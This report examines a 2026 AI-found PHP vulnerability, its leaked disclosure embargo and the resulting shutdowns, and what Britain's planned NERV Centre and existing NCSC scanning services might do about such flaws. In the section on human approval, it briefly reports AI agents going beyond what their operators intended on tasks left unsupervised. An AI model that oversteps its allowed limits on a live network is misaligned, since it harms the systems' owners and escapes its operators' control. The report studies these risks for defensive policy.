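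Developers have always had to put some flaws aside because nobody could see how to exploit them, and with limited time that was often sensible. But a better AI model may be able to exploit those flaws, even in old software that hasn't changed. AI has also given the PHP team many reports to check. Between July and mid-October, the team worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, while publishing 15 genuine vulnerabilities.

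### Ten weeks of secrecy and a leak

The PHP case is a fairly good example of how coordinated disclosure works and how it goes wrong. From 11 August, everyone working on security at the foundation treated the flaw as their top priority, and some eventually worked through weekends. Companies that protect or host large numbers of websites, including Cloudflare, Akamai, Microsoft and Amazon, prepared temporary defences for customers who couldn't patch immediately. This work depended on a growing number of people keeping quiet until the release, which the foundation had planned for 22 October.

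| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the memory-limit flaw privately |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to exploit it |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, evening | PHP's public warning of a release the next day spreads |
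| 21 October, 03:02 UTC | Cloudflare switches on rules to block attacks |
| 21 October, 13:30 UTC | PHP releases the patches |
| 21 October | Governments and companies take websites offline |
| 23 October | A further critical PHP flaw becomes public |
| 24 October | The Treasury announces the £130 million |
| 28 October | Reports appear of a break-in at a US government-linked network |

The secrecy failed when the catalogue numbers leaked and when Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and Greig reports that they sped up other people's attempts to build exploits. The foundation brought the release forward by a day but couldn't publish at once because the fix was still being packaged. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reproduced the warning, in which PHP's security team told users to prepare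 without identifying the flaws or the affected versions.

Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a company that distributes software packages, published the fix before everyone else. It had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update as soon as it was released. The foundation complained that attackers could now take the fixed software apart and work out the flaw, while most PHP users had no patch to install. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by pointing to reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports didn't hold up.

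Lorenc had a point, since Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that somebody tried to use the flaw on 17 October. But one attempt is weak grounds for protecting one company's customers while putting all the others at greater risk. Arghire also reports that mass attacks began shortly after the official release, so publishing a fix does attract attackers even when everything goes to plan. The 17 October attempt is also worrying because it came three days before the catalogue numbers leaked, which suggests either that there was an earlier leak or that someone outside the group had found the flaw independently.

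The secrecy held for about ten weeks among many organisations, some of them competitors, and broke down only two days before the planned release. OpenAI has since used the PHP case to draw up a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. Under the plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, called for a shared plan among maintainers, researchers and governments. OpenAI's plan is one company's proposal, and Chainguard's early release shows that the hard part would be getting everyone to follow an agreed plan.

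### Shutdowns and break-ins

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Greig's report links to a notice from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for main roads and waterways. The disruption also reached Finland, France, Denmark, the European Patent Office and Oxford City Council. EconoTimes reported in *PHP Security Flaws Prompt Temporary Shutdowns Across Several Countries* (2026) that operators in Australia and Brazil had also confirmed precautionary shutdowns by 24 October.

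Owners may have taken a site offline to prevent an attack before they installed the patch, so an outage doesn't necessarily mean the site was attacked. Rijo (2026) reports in *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* that the US National Security Agency urged owners to take unpatched systems offline. Krebs cites a Reuters report that an EU agency had warned before the release that websites might have to go offline. In Britain, the NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* encouraged organisations to prepare to update their PHP systems immediately.

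Reports from that day seem to conflict on whether attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Krebs wrote that they were, and Cloudflare said it had detected some exploitation. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported that somebody had published a working exploit online. The PHP Foundation had seen several supposed exploits circulate the evening before and found none that worked. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr saw people attacking with tools they had written using AI, but said that "nobody has been successful to date" (Greig, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026).

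Most of this disagreement comes from failing to separate attempted attacks from successful ones. Security companies often say "exploitation" when they mean somebody has sent an attack, whether or not it worked. Attackers had certainly made attempts by 21 October. As of 19:00 UTC that day, the available reports had not confirmed any break-ins, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026).

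Break-ins came to light within days. At one European government body, attackers obtained scrambled copies of passwords and the secrets behind its two-step logins, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). There were signs that they had used AI agents. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) described attacks on targets in four countries by hackers with links to China, who compromised 24 firewalls, the devices meant to keep attackers out, and got into a network connected to the US government.

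Even so, Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* on 30 October that the mass hacking of websites many people feared had largely not happened. It's hard to say how much the shutdowns contributed, since the patches and Cloudflare's filtering must have helped too, and the exploit was difficult to build. For a site that only publishes information, a day offline does little harm compared with a possible break-in. The decision is much harder for a service that people need that day, and on 21 October the owners of such services had to decide without knowing whether anyone had a working exploit.

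### What a national vulnerability centre could have changed

The NERV Centre did not exist in October, but its stated job is to find weaknesses in the country's systems, so the PHP flaws are an obvious test case. Such a centre could have helped at four points, of which finding the flaws is probably the least promising.

A centre that used AI models to search PHP for flaws in the spring of 2026 could easily have found nothing, as other searches apparently did. It would have had a better chance if it had repeated the search with each new model and included old bug reports that developers had set aside. The 2020 report was on PHP's public bug tracker, where attackers could also read it. PHP's own team had noticed the problem in 2024, so finding it again would have added little by itself. The team lacked proof that the flaw was dangerous, and it lacked people with time to fix it. A British centre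 could have provided the proof by building an exploit privately, and paid for the people with a modest grant, much as German public money had paid for the audit.

On the day of the release, many operators were still trying to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether it had installed properly, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A centre could have compiled a list of affected British systems during the ten weeks of secrecy without telling anyone why. Internet scans give a rough starting point. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses worldwide running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them, about 15%, reported a version the project no longer supports.

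An outside scan misses a lot, however, because many servers don't reveal their version. Some suppliers also fix an old version without changing its number, so a server that looks out of date may be safe. Firewalls like the 24 that were compromised could also be left out, because a hospital listing all its websites would probably not think to include its firewall. A useful list would need information from suppliers and from inside organisations, and collecting it would take much more work than scanning.

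The NCSC already warned server owners in general terms. With a good list, a centre could have told a particular council which of its servers to patch first, and perhaps which ones it could safely leave running. This could have kept some services from going offline unnecessarily. Sending such warnings before 20 October would have been risky, because each extra person who knew about the flaw could have leaked it. A centre could have reduced that risk by asking the companies that filter web traffic to protect essential services first, without telling the services.

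A centre could probably have made the most difference by checking that owners had patched, because nobody else has the job of doing that for the whole country. The PHP project publishes a fix, but Linux distributors, hosting companies and device makers then have to pass it on, and the owner often has to install it. This takes longer than updating a browser, as Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, explained to Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. Only 85,000 of VirusTotal's 5.1 million addresses, under 2%, reported the latest version available just before the emergency release. This understates how many were up to date, since some hid their version, but it doesn't suggest that most owners patch quickly. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

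A week after the release, the US cyber security agency CISA was still urging federal agencies to install it (Kelly, 2026, *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*). A British centre could have scanned again after a day, a week and a month, and phoned the owners of systems that were still vulnerable. It would also have needed some power to make them act, or at least someone to send to help owners who lacked the expertise, such as a council whose only PHP expert left years ago.

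One round of checks would not have been enough, because another critical flaw became public on 23 October, two days after the patches. It was in the feature that tracks the progress of file uploads. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that PHP was still preparing the fix. Tzadik and colleagues had written that October's patch removed every variant of the original problem. That now looks optimistic, since one of the bugs they reported was in the same feature, although the new flaw may have a different cause. Even owners who installed October's patches on the first day went nearly four weeks without an official patch for the new, publicly known flaw.

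## The NERV Centre: searching the country's systems for weaknesses

The government has described the NERV Centre in a single sentence, in which HM Treasury says the £70 million centre will use AI tools to "identify cyber vulnerabilities across our critical infrastructure and the economy". Taken literally, this covers finding flaws but not reporting them or getting them fixed, though it would be strange for the centre to stop there. "The economy" could mean a few hundred large companies or every shop with a website.

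As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published anything more about how the centre will work. Six basic facts are missing, and the closest clues come from other programmes.

| Not published | Closest clue |
|---|---|
| Which body will run it | The NCSC already scans British systems for known flaws |
| When it will open | None |
| How many staff it will have | None |
| What legal powers it will have | Ministers are considering changes to a bill on the security of essential services |
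| Whether organisations can refuse to take part | Owners can opt out of the NCSC's scans |
| How far its tools will act without human approval | In a government trial, people checked what the AI found |

The National Cyber Action Plan, which Jarvis had promised for the summer, may provide some answers. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in mid-October that Narayan, the AI minister, was still promising it "soon". The plans could also change. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has ordered a review of the government's cyber defences after a late-November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that may have involved AI tools.

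The NCSC is the most likely host, because it already does smaller versions of most of this work. But Narayan announced in October that he, the security minister and the cyber minister would lead the use of frontier AI to search government systems. Ministers may therefore prefer to keep the centre in a department and have the NCSC advise it.

### Two kinds of search

The centre's name joins two jobs that need different methods. Exposure scanning looks for systems with published flaws, while flaw hunting examines the software itself to find flaws that nobody knew about. Defenders already use AI for both, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's spending watchdog.

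Exposure scanning starts with a list of systems. A scanner can work through the country's internet addresses, but somebody then has to find out who owns each machine, and an address may lead only to a hosting company with thousands of customers. Computers inside a private network, such as those controlling the pumps at a waterworks, don't show up unless the owner supplies a list.

The scanner then probes each system, usually by requesting a page and checking the reply for the software's name and version. The PHP flaws showed how misleading these version numbers can be, so the next step is to confirm the match. The centre could ask the owner, or send a harmless request that would get a particular reply only from a vulnerable system.

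Confirmed cases need ranking, because nobody can deal with them all at once. A flaw that attackers are already using on a hospital machine that anyone can reach should come well before the same flaw on a parish council's events page. The centre would then notify the owners, as a small government service does in the Isle of Man, which is not part of the UK. According to CSC's *Vulnerability Advisory Service*, each of that service's notices gives the affected internet address, a score for how serious the flaw is, and whatever is publicly known about it. After notifying the owners, the NERV Centre would need to scan again to see whether they had acted.

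The search for flaws starts with a list of programs rather than machines. Good candidates would be those that many British services share and that foreign technology companies have little reason to check, such as the software behind council tax or hospital bookings. An AI model reads the code and tests possible flaws in a sealed-off copy of the program, much as Mythos did in Anthropic's experiments, so live services are not at risk.

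Here the centre would follow coordinated disclosure and notify the software's maker first, since telling thousands of owners early would risk a leak like the one in October. Once the patch is out, the centre would check that it works. Because the flaw is then known, the exposure scanners can look for systems that still have it.

It makes sense to do exposure scanning and flaw hunting in one place, because the scanners' records would show which programs British hospitals and power companies depend on, and therefore which are most worth reading for flaws. The records would also let the centre work out who needs a warning before a patch comes out. The Treasury hasn't said whether NERV will work like this, or how it will split its money between the two jobs. AI is more of a breakthrough for flaw hunting than for exposure scanning, where older tools already do most of the probing, though an AI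 model could write a new check soon after a flaw becomes public, or identify a machine's owner.

Human approval matters most when a tool tests a live system, because even a well-meant test can crash it. The Treasury promised "agentic AI" for the Cyber Shield but only "AI tools" for NERV, and it is unclear whether the difference is deliberate. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in September about several cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one or more at AISI. The operators had typically given the agent a task and some rules, then left it alone for hours or days. An agent that exceeded its operator's intentions on a hospital's network could do more damage than the flaw it was looking for, so a sensible rule would let the tools read and list freely but require a person's approval before they test anything in use.

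### What the NCSC already does

Since 2022, the NCSC has scanned any system in the UK that is reachable from the internet, looking for flaws that are common or could do a lot of harm. It gives the example of a web server whose login page shows that it runs "version X", which has a known flaw. If a later scan finds version Y, the owner has fixed the flaw. By repeating its scans, the NCSC can track how quickly the country fixes a flaw after it becomes public.

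The scanners keep whatever the server sends back, along with the time and the addresses involved. The NCSC designs the requests to collect as little as possible, and promises to delete any personal information it picks up by accident. A senior technical specialist verifies each probe before use. The requests come from two published addresses and are labelled as the NCSC's where possible, so administrators can tell them apart from an attack. Owners can opt out by emailing the NCSC a list of their addresses.

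These scans check only the outside of a system. They also select systems by where they are hosted, so they would presumably miss a British charity whose website runs in a Dublin data centre. If NERV is to search "across our critical infrastructure", it will have to look inside networks too, since much of the equipment that runs power stations and railways is not, or at least should not be, directly connected to the internet.

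The NCSC's Early Warning service passes on information that others have collected. Organisations register their internet addresses and domain names for free, and the NCSC alerts them if any appear in its feeds from public, commercial and confidential sources. An alert may concern a possible break-in, other suspicious activity, or a vulnerable service that is open to the internet. The service works well for organisations that have heard of it and keep their list of addresses up to date. An organisation that forgot to register an old server, which may well be the one nobody has patched, gets no warning about it.

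The NCSC looks for unknown flaws with its own researchers and, since 2025, with outside researchers through its Vulnerability Research Initiative. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Launches Vulnerability Research Institute to Boost UK Resilience* describes a core team that passes the NCSC's requirements to industry partners and follows their progress. The NCSC wants to learn what flaws particular products have, how to reduce the risk from them, and what methods and tools the researchers use. It says it encourages the products' makers to fix the flaws it finds. When it launched the scheme, it also wanted to bring in experts on using AI for this research.

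Kevin Robertson of the security company Acumen Cyber said the scheme could be "another flop", according to ITPro's *Industry welcomes the NCSC’s new Vulnerability Research Initiative*. Kev Breen of Immersive, also a security company, welcomed it because the NCSC can't keep experts in every niche. But he pointed out that the scheme doesn't pay rewards for flaws, while Microsoft offers up to $300,000 for some of them. The NCSC has not named its partners or published a count of the flaws they have found, so outsiders can't tell how well the scheme has worked.

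NERV could plausibly combine these three services, add AI and run them on a larger scale. This is an inference from the centre's name and the existing services, none of which appear in the Treasury's sentence. If it's right, the new money would mainly fund work the NCSC can't do now, such as looking inside private networks and reading large amounts of code. If NERV is a separate body, both it and the Cyber Shield might end up scanning the same addresses as the NCSC.

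The US government has tried something similar with Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating the response to vulnerabilities found with AI. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts thought that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. NERV may be most useful for helping organisations make the same decision.

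### The 500 flaws

In the week of the PHP shutdowns, Narayan told the BBC about 500 flaws in some public sector systems that nobody had known of until AI tools found them, as Stan reported. Stan's report doesn't identify the tools or the systems, or state how serious the flaws were or whether anyone had fixed them. No published account seems to explain the figure. The most likely source is the government's own AI trials, but their totals don't match it.

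| Published in 2026 | Number | What it counts | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 407 | Findings in public code at nine government organisations | All critical ones |
| 12 October | Over 1,000 | Potential vulnerabilities from two pilots across government | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| 19 to 25 October | 500 | "Previously unknown" flaws in parts of the public sector | Not stated |
| 1 December | 1,352 | Findings in 548 code collections at 18 departments | All critical ones |

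The 407 findings came from a month of weekly hackathons, events at which teams of programmers work intensively on a problem. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, organised them. According to GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, each team got access to AI models and built its own method for searching code that the government had already put online. GC3 doesn't list the models, but one team wrote five reusable sets of instructions for Anthropic's Claude.

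Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first and gave the results to a model as leads. The model read the code, tried to combine separate weaknesses into a complete route of attack, and checked whether each one was real. A different team passed every code collection through six AI agents in a row, each challenging the one before. In one case an agent lowered the rating of a finding after identifying a backup mechanism. A person still checked every line of the results.

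The most interesting flaw was in code supporting an important government service. The department kept the code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, and had set it up to run certain tasks automatically. Normally, GitHub doesn't let a stranger start such tasks just by proposing a change to the code. But here a comment on somebody else's proposal was enough to start them, and the system then ran part of the comment as a command. Anyone could have posted a comment containing a command and possibly stolen the keys needed to change the code.

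The GitHub flaw was a logic error, so it adds some of the evidence missing from Anthropic's April results. It is probably also the flaw that newspapers described in December as a way for outsiders to run malicious code on an unnamed government service, since the descriptions match closely. If so, the attacker's commands would have run on GitHub's automation machine rather than directly on the service, though GC3 thought they could have led to a much wider break-in.

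GC3 then planned a second phase to cover code that isn't public and more departments. The later totals probably include the original 407, because the Cabinet Office linked to GC3's account when it reported more than a thousand. Chapman calls the whole effort Project Dromos and reports that the government found no sign that attackers had used any of the flaws. The government is now spending another £24 million to extend the work. This may well be the same money as the £24 million in the Budget for cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils.

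It is unclear where Narayan's figure of 500 comes from. GC3 wrote that departments already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other protections in place, so perhaps 500 of the thousand or more findings were new. Narayan may also have been giving an older total or talking about a different project.

Even if the 500 do come from the pilots, the number doesn't measure how much danger the public sector was in. A single flaw that lets strangers read benefit records would matter more than 499 minor configuration errors on internal test machines. The government has not published a breakdown by severity even for the 1,352. It has confirmed that departments fixed all the critical ones, but that confirmation doesn't cover the rest, and the Cabinet Office's claim in October that the pilots had helped "identify and fix" over a thousand is hard to check.

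A total is also hard to interpret without knowing how much code the teams searched. The 1,352 findings average about two and a half per code collection, but a collection can be a few pages or millions of lines. A higher number next year could mean worse code or a better search. Departments can't assume that the code is now free of flaws, either. In November, Lojo (2026) reported in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* that a researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws in government code. The pilots may not have covered that code, or they may have missed the flaws.

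For NERV, the method is more informative than the totals. Running the models for the month cost GC3 only £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding participants' wages. GC3 concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, and that agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them.

That first conclusion is reassuring, because the best models are American and Britain could lose access to them. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in June the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models. By October AISI was testing new models again, but it would still be risky for a national centre to rely on one company's product. If slightly weaker models read code nearly as well, NERV could switch between suppliers or run an open model on its own computers.

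An open model would also help with private code. GC3 chose public code partly because it could send that code to AI companies with little extra review. A water company would probably be much more reluctant to let a government centre send the software that controls its pumps to a company in California. AISI has tried AI on a private system. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using models to look for insecure settings in AISI's own research platform. They owned the system, understood it and could fix it themselves, advantages that NERV won't have.

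### Why most alerts can be wrong

People would have to check NERV's alerts even if its scanner were very accurate, because false alarms can outnumber correct alerts when a flaw is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose the centre scans 100,000 systems for a flaw that 1% of them have, and its scanner catches 95% of the vulnerable systems and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would correctly flag 950 systems and wrongly flag 1,980.

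| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not vulnerable | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

Only about a third of the alerts, 950 of 2,930, are real. The scanner rarely flags a safe system, but there are 99 safe systems for every vulnerable one, so false alarms outnumber real cases. If a specialist needs half an hour to check each alert, checking them all for this one flaw would take most of a working year. If the centre skips the checking and emails everyone, two out of three recipients will spend time on a problem they don't have, and may ignore the next email.

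Catching every vulnerable system would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, which would still be about a third. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 83%. A second test can have a similar effect. If the centre ran one with the same error rates on the 2,930 alerts, about 900 real cases and 40 false ones would remain, but the centre would miss nearly 50 more vulnerable systems. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If both rely on the version number, both will wrongly flag a server whose old version has been quietly repaired. GC3's chain of six agents was meant to bring this kind of benefit, but GC3 hasn't published how many false alarms each stage removed.

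The share of real alerts also depends on timing. On the day a patch comes out, perhaps half of the systems using a program are vulnerable, so about 98% of this scanner's alerts would be right and the centre could safely warn everyone at once. Months later, when few systems are still vulnerable, most alerts would be false, and the centre would do better to phone people and ask.

### Permission to look

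Scanning other people's networks can be a crime. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence for someone to use a computer to try to access programs or data they know they aren't authorised to access. This basic offence carries up to two years in prison and doesn't require intent to cause harm. Another offence, which carries up to ten years, covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to disrupt a computer or is reckless about doing so. Security researchers have campaigned for years for a legal defence for people who look for flaws in good faith.

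The Act dates from before the public web and doesn't mention scanning. The NCSC doesn't give a legal basis in its description of its scans, but it stresses that they contact a server much as a web browser would. The likely argument is that anyone who puts a website online agrees to ordinary requests. That is reasonable for reading a version number, but the argument gets weaker as a test comes closer to an attack. Trying a password or triggering a flaw to see if it works would need more than this implied agreement.

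The simplest solution would be for NERV to sign an agreement with each of Britain's large energy, water and transport companies, which are limited in number, about what it may test and when. Companies already pay specialists to attack them on agreed terms, and in November the NCSC launched a scheme for realistic simulated attacks on critical infrastructure (Chapman, 2026, *NCSC launches new CyAS scheme to bolster UK cyber resilience*). If a cloud company or equipment supplier controls part of a system, it would have to agree too.

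Owners can also do the scanning themselves. ITPro's *NCSC project will help UK businesses identify security vulnerabilities* describes an earlier NCSC trial that gave businesses free scripts to check for particular critical flaws. NERV could hand out better AI tools in the same way and ask only for the results. But the organisations with the worst security are probably the least likely to take part.

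Forcing operators to accept scans would need a legal power. Regulators in sectors such as energy and water can already inspect operators under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, or appoint someone else to do it, so they could perhaps appoint NERV. GCHQ can get warrants to interfere with equipment, but Parliament designed these for collecting intelligence, so using them to check a water company's firewall would be odd. The government could also add a scanning power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it is already considering amending, but the changes it has mentioned cover only AI systems that escape human control and the reporting of serious incidents.

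These legal issues mostly concern exposure scanning and tests on live networks. To hunt for flaws in software, the centre can usually get a copy and examine it on its own machines, though the licence may restrict taking it apart, so the law is no reason to delay that part of the work. Nobody could sign agreements with millions of small firms, so for the wider economy NERV will probably have to stick to the kind of outside scan that the NCSC already does.

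Owners may also refuse because a central list of the unpatched weaknesses in Britain's infrastructure would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service. The centre could reduce the risk by deleting details once an owner has fixed a flaw and by keeping each sector's records separate, but it can't warn people about weaknesses without holding some record of them.

### Would GCHQ keep some of the flaws?

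If the NCSC runs the centre, the centre will be part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also breaks into computers. GCHQ can use a flaw that nobody else knows about to spy on a hostile state or a terrorist group, but only until the maker patches it. Critics of this arrangement often point to the WannaCry attack of 2017, which spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly kept secret for years, until somebody stole and published the agency's exploit. The attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so slow patching was also to blame.

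GCHQ published its procedure for such decisions, the Equities Process, in 2018. The starting position is that telling the maker about a flaw is in the national interest, and anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret has to make a case for it. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, reviews each new flaw. If the panel doesn't agree to disclose it, a board, usually chaired by a senior NCSC official, decides. A committee under the head of the NCSC supervises the board, and the hardest cases can go to the director of GCHQ and the Foreign Secretary.

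The officials weigh how useful the flaw is for intelligence, how likely someone else is to find and use it, what damage that would do, and whether the flaw can be fixed or the harm limited. If they keep a flaw secret, they must review the decision within a year. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers, checks how GCHQ applies the process.

Some evidence suggests that the process leads to disclosure even when a flaw would be valuable. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let malware spread from machine to machine as WannaCry did. But outsiders hear only about the flaws that GCHQ discloses, so they can't work out how often it keeps one for intelligence use.

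The process would not affect NERV's exposure scanning, because those flaws are already public. It would also matter little for software that only British councils or hospitals use, since GCHQ has hardly any reason to spy on them through it. The conflict is over products used worldwide, such as phones, routers and industrial controllers, which a search of critical infrastructure would also turn up. For those, the process would presumably apply if the NCSC hosts the centre. If a government department hosts it, the published rules don't clearly cover it, and ministers would have to decide whether the process applies.

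The process leaves out flaws in software that the maker no longer supports, on the grounds that nobody would write a patch. This could cause trouble because infrastructure companies run a lot of legacy technology. They would still want to know about such a flaw so that they could disconnect the machine or put a barrier in front of it. NERV would need its own rule for these cases.

AI has also weakened the case for keeping flaws secret. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP flaw on the same day, and Wiz followed soon after. If several companies are reading the same code with similar models, one of them is more likely to find a flaw that GCHQ has kept secret. A yearly review looks slow when open models have been trailing the best closed ones by about four to seven months. Ministers could avoid most of the problem by promising that NERV will report every new flaw it finds to the software's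 maker, whatever GCHQ does with flaws it finds elsewhere. GCHQ would lose some opportunities, but companies would have a much better reason to let the centre search their systems.

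## Getting flaws fixed once they are found

The British government already runs the Vulnerability Monitoring Service, which finds weaknesses in other organisations' systems and presses the owners to fix them. It covers only the public sector and checks systems only from the outside, so it is less ambitious than the NERV Centre sounds, but the government has published results for it.

### What the monitoring service scans

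The Government Digital Service, which builds shared technology for the public sector, runs the monitoring service. It scans 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 types of flaw, according to a February 2026 UK government press release, *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84%*. The public sector has more than half a million domains (internet names such as those ending in gov.uk), according to Palmer (2026) in *How DSIT Protects Thousands of UK Orgs from Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Their owners range from parish councils to the NHS.

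The Government Digital Service's *Vulnerability monitoring service* describes two levels of monitoring. Every domain with a public-sector ending automatically gets the basic level, which looks for mistakes in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Extended monitoring is free but available only on request. It also looks for flaws in websites, files left public by mistake, and network connections that the owner should have closed. The published figures don't show how many of the 6,000 bodies have extended monitoring.

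Mistakes are easy to make in the domain name system (DNS), which matches web addresses to servers. Suppose a council rents a cloud server for a public consultation and gives the site a name ending in gov.uk. It later stops renting the server but forgets to delete the DNS entry. A fraudster who manages to rent the same space can then put a fake council tax page at a genuine government address. Specialists call the forgotten entry a dangling resource. The Government Digital Service's *Detectify surface monitoring tool* explains that staff look for these entries with a commercial scanner, which repeats its DNS checks every eight hours.

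If the service finds a critical flaw in a government organisation, staff email or phone the owner. For other public bodies, they contact the organisation's central cyber security team, which may have to pass the warning on to whoever runs the affected system. Less urgent findings go straight into an organisation's security software or appear on the NCSC's online portal.

### What the 84% cut measures

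The 84% refers to domain-related flaws, for which the median fix time fell from 50 days to 8. A median of eight days means that half of the fixes took longer.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix domain-related flaws | 50 days | 8 days | down 84% |
| Median time to fix other flaws | 53 days | 32 days | down 40% |
| Critical domain-related flaws still open | not published | not published | down 75% |

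The service measures how long flaws take to fix, whether or not anyone has attacked them, although the press release's headline calls these "cyber-attack fix times". Domain-related flaws are among the easiest to fix. For example, someone can delete a forgotten DNS entry in a few minutes without shutting down a service. The 40% cut for other flaws is therefore a better guide to what warnings can achieve with out-of-date software. Even that may be optimistic for the equipment inside a hospital or a power station, which the service doesn't scan.

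It is unclear where the 50-day starting figure comes from. In the main text of the release, the government says that before the service existed, a DNS weakness could go "unnoticed" for nearly two months. In the notes, it says the times run from when an organisation receives an alert. These descriptions conflict, because a flaw that nobody has noticed can't have triggered an alert. Perhaps the figure comes from the service's first months or from an earlier, simpler alert system. The release gives no dates for the comparison.

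Measuring fix times from the alert also leaves out the time before anyone finds the flaw. This hardly matters for DNS checks, which run every eight hours. But the UK government runs some other checks daily on gov.uk domains and only fortnightly on the rest of the public sector. With a fortnightly check, a flaw goes unseen for a week on average.

The service may add to the delay on purpose. Nick Woodcraft, who runs it, said at a conference in June that sending an organisation 15 problems at once annoys its staff, Palmer reported. His team began to "drip feed" the problems instead. This is sensible, but if the team starts timing each problem only when it reports it, the published fix time will be shorter than the time the problem was open. The government hasn't explained how it counts these cases.

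Even with these reservations, the improvement is probably real. The number of critical domain-related flaws still open fell by 75%, and that figure doesn't depend on when you start timing a fix. But the government hasn't compared organisations that received alerts with similar ones that didn't, so other changes may have contributed.

### Is eight days fast enough?

The security company Rapid7 found that attackers began exploiting 71% of exploited flaws within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). By that standard, eight days is slightly too slow and 32 days is much too slow. The comparison is loose because a forgotten DNS entry has no disclosure date, but it does apply to software flaws such as those in PHP, where mass attacks began shortly after the patch came out.

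Other organisations seem to be even slower. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which should be the most urgent. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) gives data on 1,293 firms from Detectify, whose scanner the government uses. Between 86% and 97% of these firms' open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old.

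Detectify's percentages make owners look slower to fix flaws than they are, because a list of open flaws leaves out those already fixed and so overrepresents the ones that take a long time to fix. The percentages do show that many serious flaws stay open for months. Detectify and Rapid7 both sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about slow patching.

### Persuading owners to act

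The UK government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* requires central departments and the public bodies they oversee to let the service scan them. Departments must also supply the information that the scanning team asks for, but the policy only recommends that they name somebody to receive the findings and act on them. A department can opt out of scanning if it formally manages the risk and informs the Government Digital Service.

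Breandán Knowlton-Hung, the civil service's deputy chief information security officer, argues that orders would achieve little anyway. "We didn't order those fixes," he told a conference in September (Poireault, 2026, *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit*). In his view, local teams made the repairs because the service helped them. The government had issued standards under its 2022 cyber strategy, but people often didn't follow them because they lacked the money or had to deal with other risks first. He now wants to keep central orders for a few dangers that could harm everyone.

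The way the service writes its alerts supports his argument. A small council doesn't need to understand DNS, so the service warns that the council could lose access to its website if it doesn't fix the problem. The service also has staff who can help an organisation with a repair. An automatic email with a severity score would be cheaper, but the recipient may not know what to do.

Persuasion works best when the repair is cheap and the owner didn't know about the flaw, and less well when the owner knows but can't afford to fix it. If a health trust needs £2 million to replace a system, explaining the danger clearly won't provide the money. NERV would face this problem more often than the monitoring service does, because it is supposed to cover infrastructure, where repairs tend to cost more.

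### The patch wave

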